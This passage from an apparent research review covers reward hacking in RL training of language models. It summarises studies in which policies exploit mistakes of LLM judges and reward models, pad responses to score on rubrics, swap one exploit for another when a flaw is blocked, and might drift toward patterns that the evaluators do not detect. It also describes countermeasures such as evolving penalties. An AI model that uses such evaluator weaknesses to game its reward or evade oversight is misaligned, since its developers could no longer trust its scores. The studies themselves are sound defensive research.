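Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but well over a third of the new credits it gave early in training were wrong by the panel's standard. Training increases whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, so the judge's mistakes are more common among new credits than among criteria in general.

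Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as those with 7 billion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the response only implied, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other judge.

A held-out panel can still miss the problem if it uses the same rubric as the training judge. On the medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, panel models given the rubric preferred the trained policy's response for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's response for 78.4% of prompts. The trained responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

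Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain, and under 9% to checking that claims were correct or that unwanted content was absent, so a policy could raise its score by adding material. The researchers did not retrain with a better-balanced rubric, so the link between these weights and the decline is only a correlation. But the disagreement is a good reason to have held-out judges score some responses without the training rubric.

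An expensive but accurate check can help even if it supplies only some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues alternated their corrupted reward with a correct one. Using the correct reward once every ten steps largely fixed the runs that had stopped improving too early, but the run that had collapsed needed it every second step. In most cases the policy kept its trigger and also learned to solve the problem, so accuracy recovered even though the exploit remained.

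### Updating the judge as the policy changes

Blocking one known flaw often leads the policy to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the exploit that had prevailed, another took its place, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other. Before training, they had predicted which exploit would appear first, and they were right in three of the four runs in which they blocked a flaw.

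Baldo and colleagues found the same with a reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs in which the worse response showed a pattern that the policy had exploited, added them to the roughly 30,000 original examples, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (78.6% compared with 78.5%). A policy trained on the new model still exploited it, mostly through different patterns.

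Their own method, Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge then checks every response against the active penalties:

r = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

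The system drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it. In the counselling run it discovered 20 patterns. Some vanished within a few steps, while others persisted at low rates until the end.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
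| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties softened the later decline and also raised the peak, which stopping early could not have done. One weakness in the counselling result is that GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmark. But the advantage held with a different grader, Kimi-K3, which gave the final policies 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without.

Baldo and colleagues trained on whole conversations, letting the policy talk to a simulated patient for up to four replies so that the reward model's input would include any repetition. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward climbed, but adding penalties kept the benchmark score high.

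The method could also use an LLM judge's score instead of the reward model's, but standard GRPO would change the strength of the penalties. Baldo and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. If they did, a penalty of 0.5 on one response in an otherwise tied group of eight would give that response the largest possible negative advantage. The method also needs an extra judge call for every response, and it can penalise a pattern only after the policy has begun to use it.

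*EvoRS* goes further and lets an agent revise the whole reward system every five steps, including the criteria, how the judge scores them and how the code combines the scores. The agent tries several revisions on the same recent responses. It adopts one only if it corrects the suspected fault, leaves the scores of sound responses intact and still distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. Li and colleagues report that the trained policy improved on the starting policy by 2.1 points on a writing benchmark and 4.8 on role-play. These were the best results among the five methods they compared under each of three evaluating judges.

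Even when the evaluator is updated, the policy and the evaluator may settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to see, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In Dynalize, for example, a policy could drift towards patterns that the model proposing the penalties does not recognise as faults, and neither the reward nor the list of penalties would reveal this drift.
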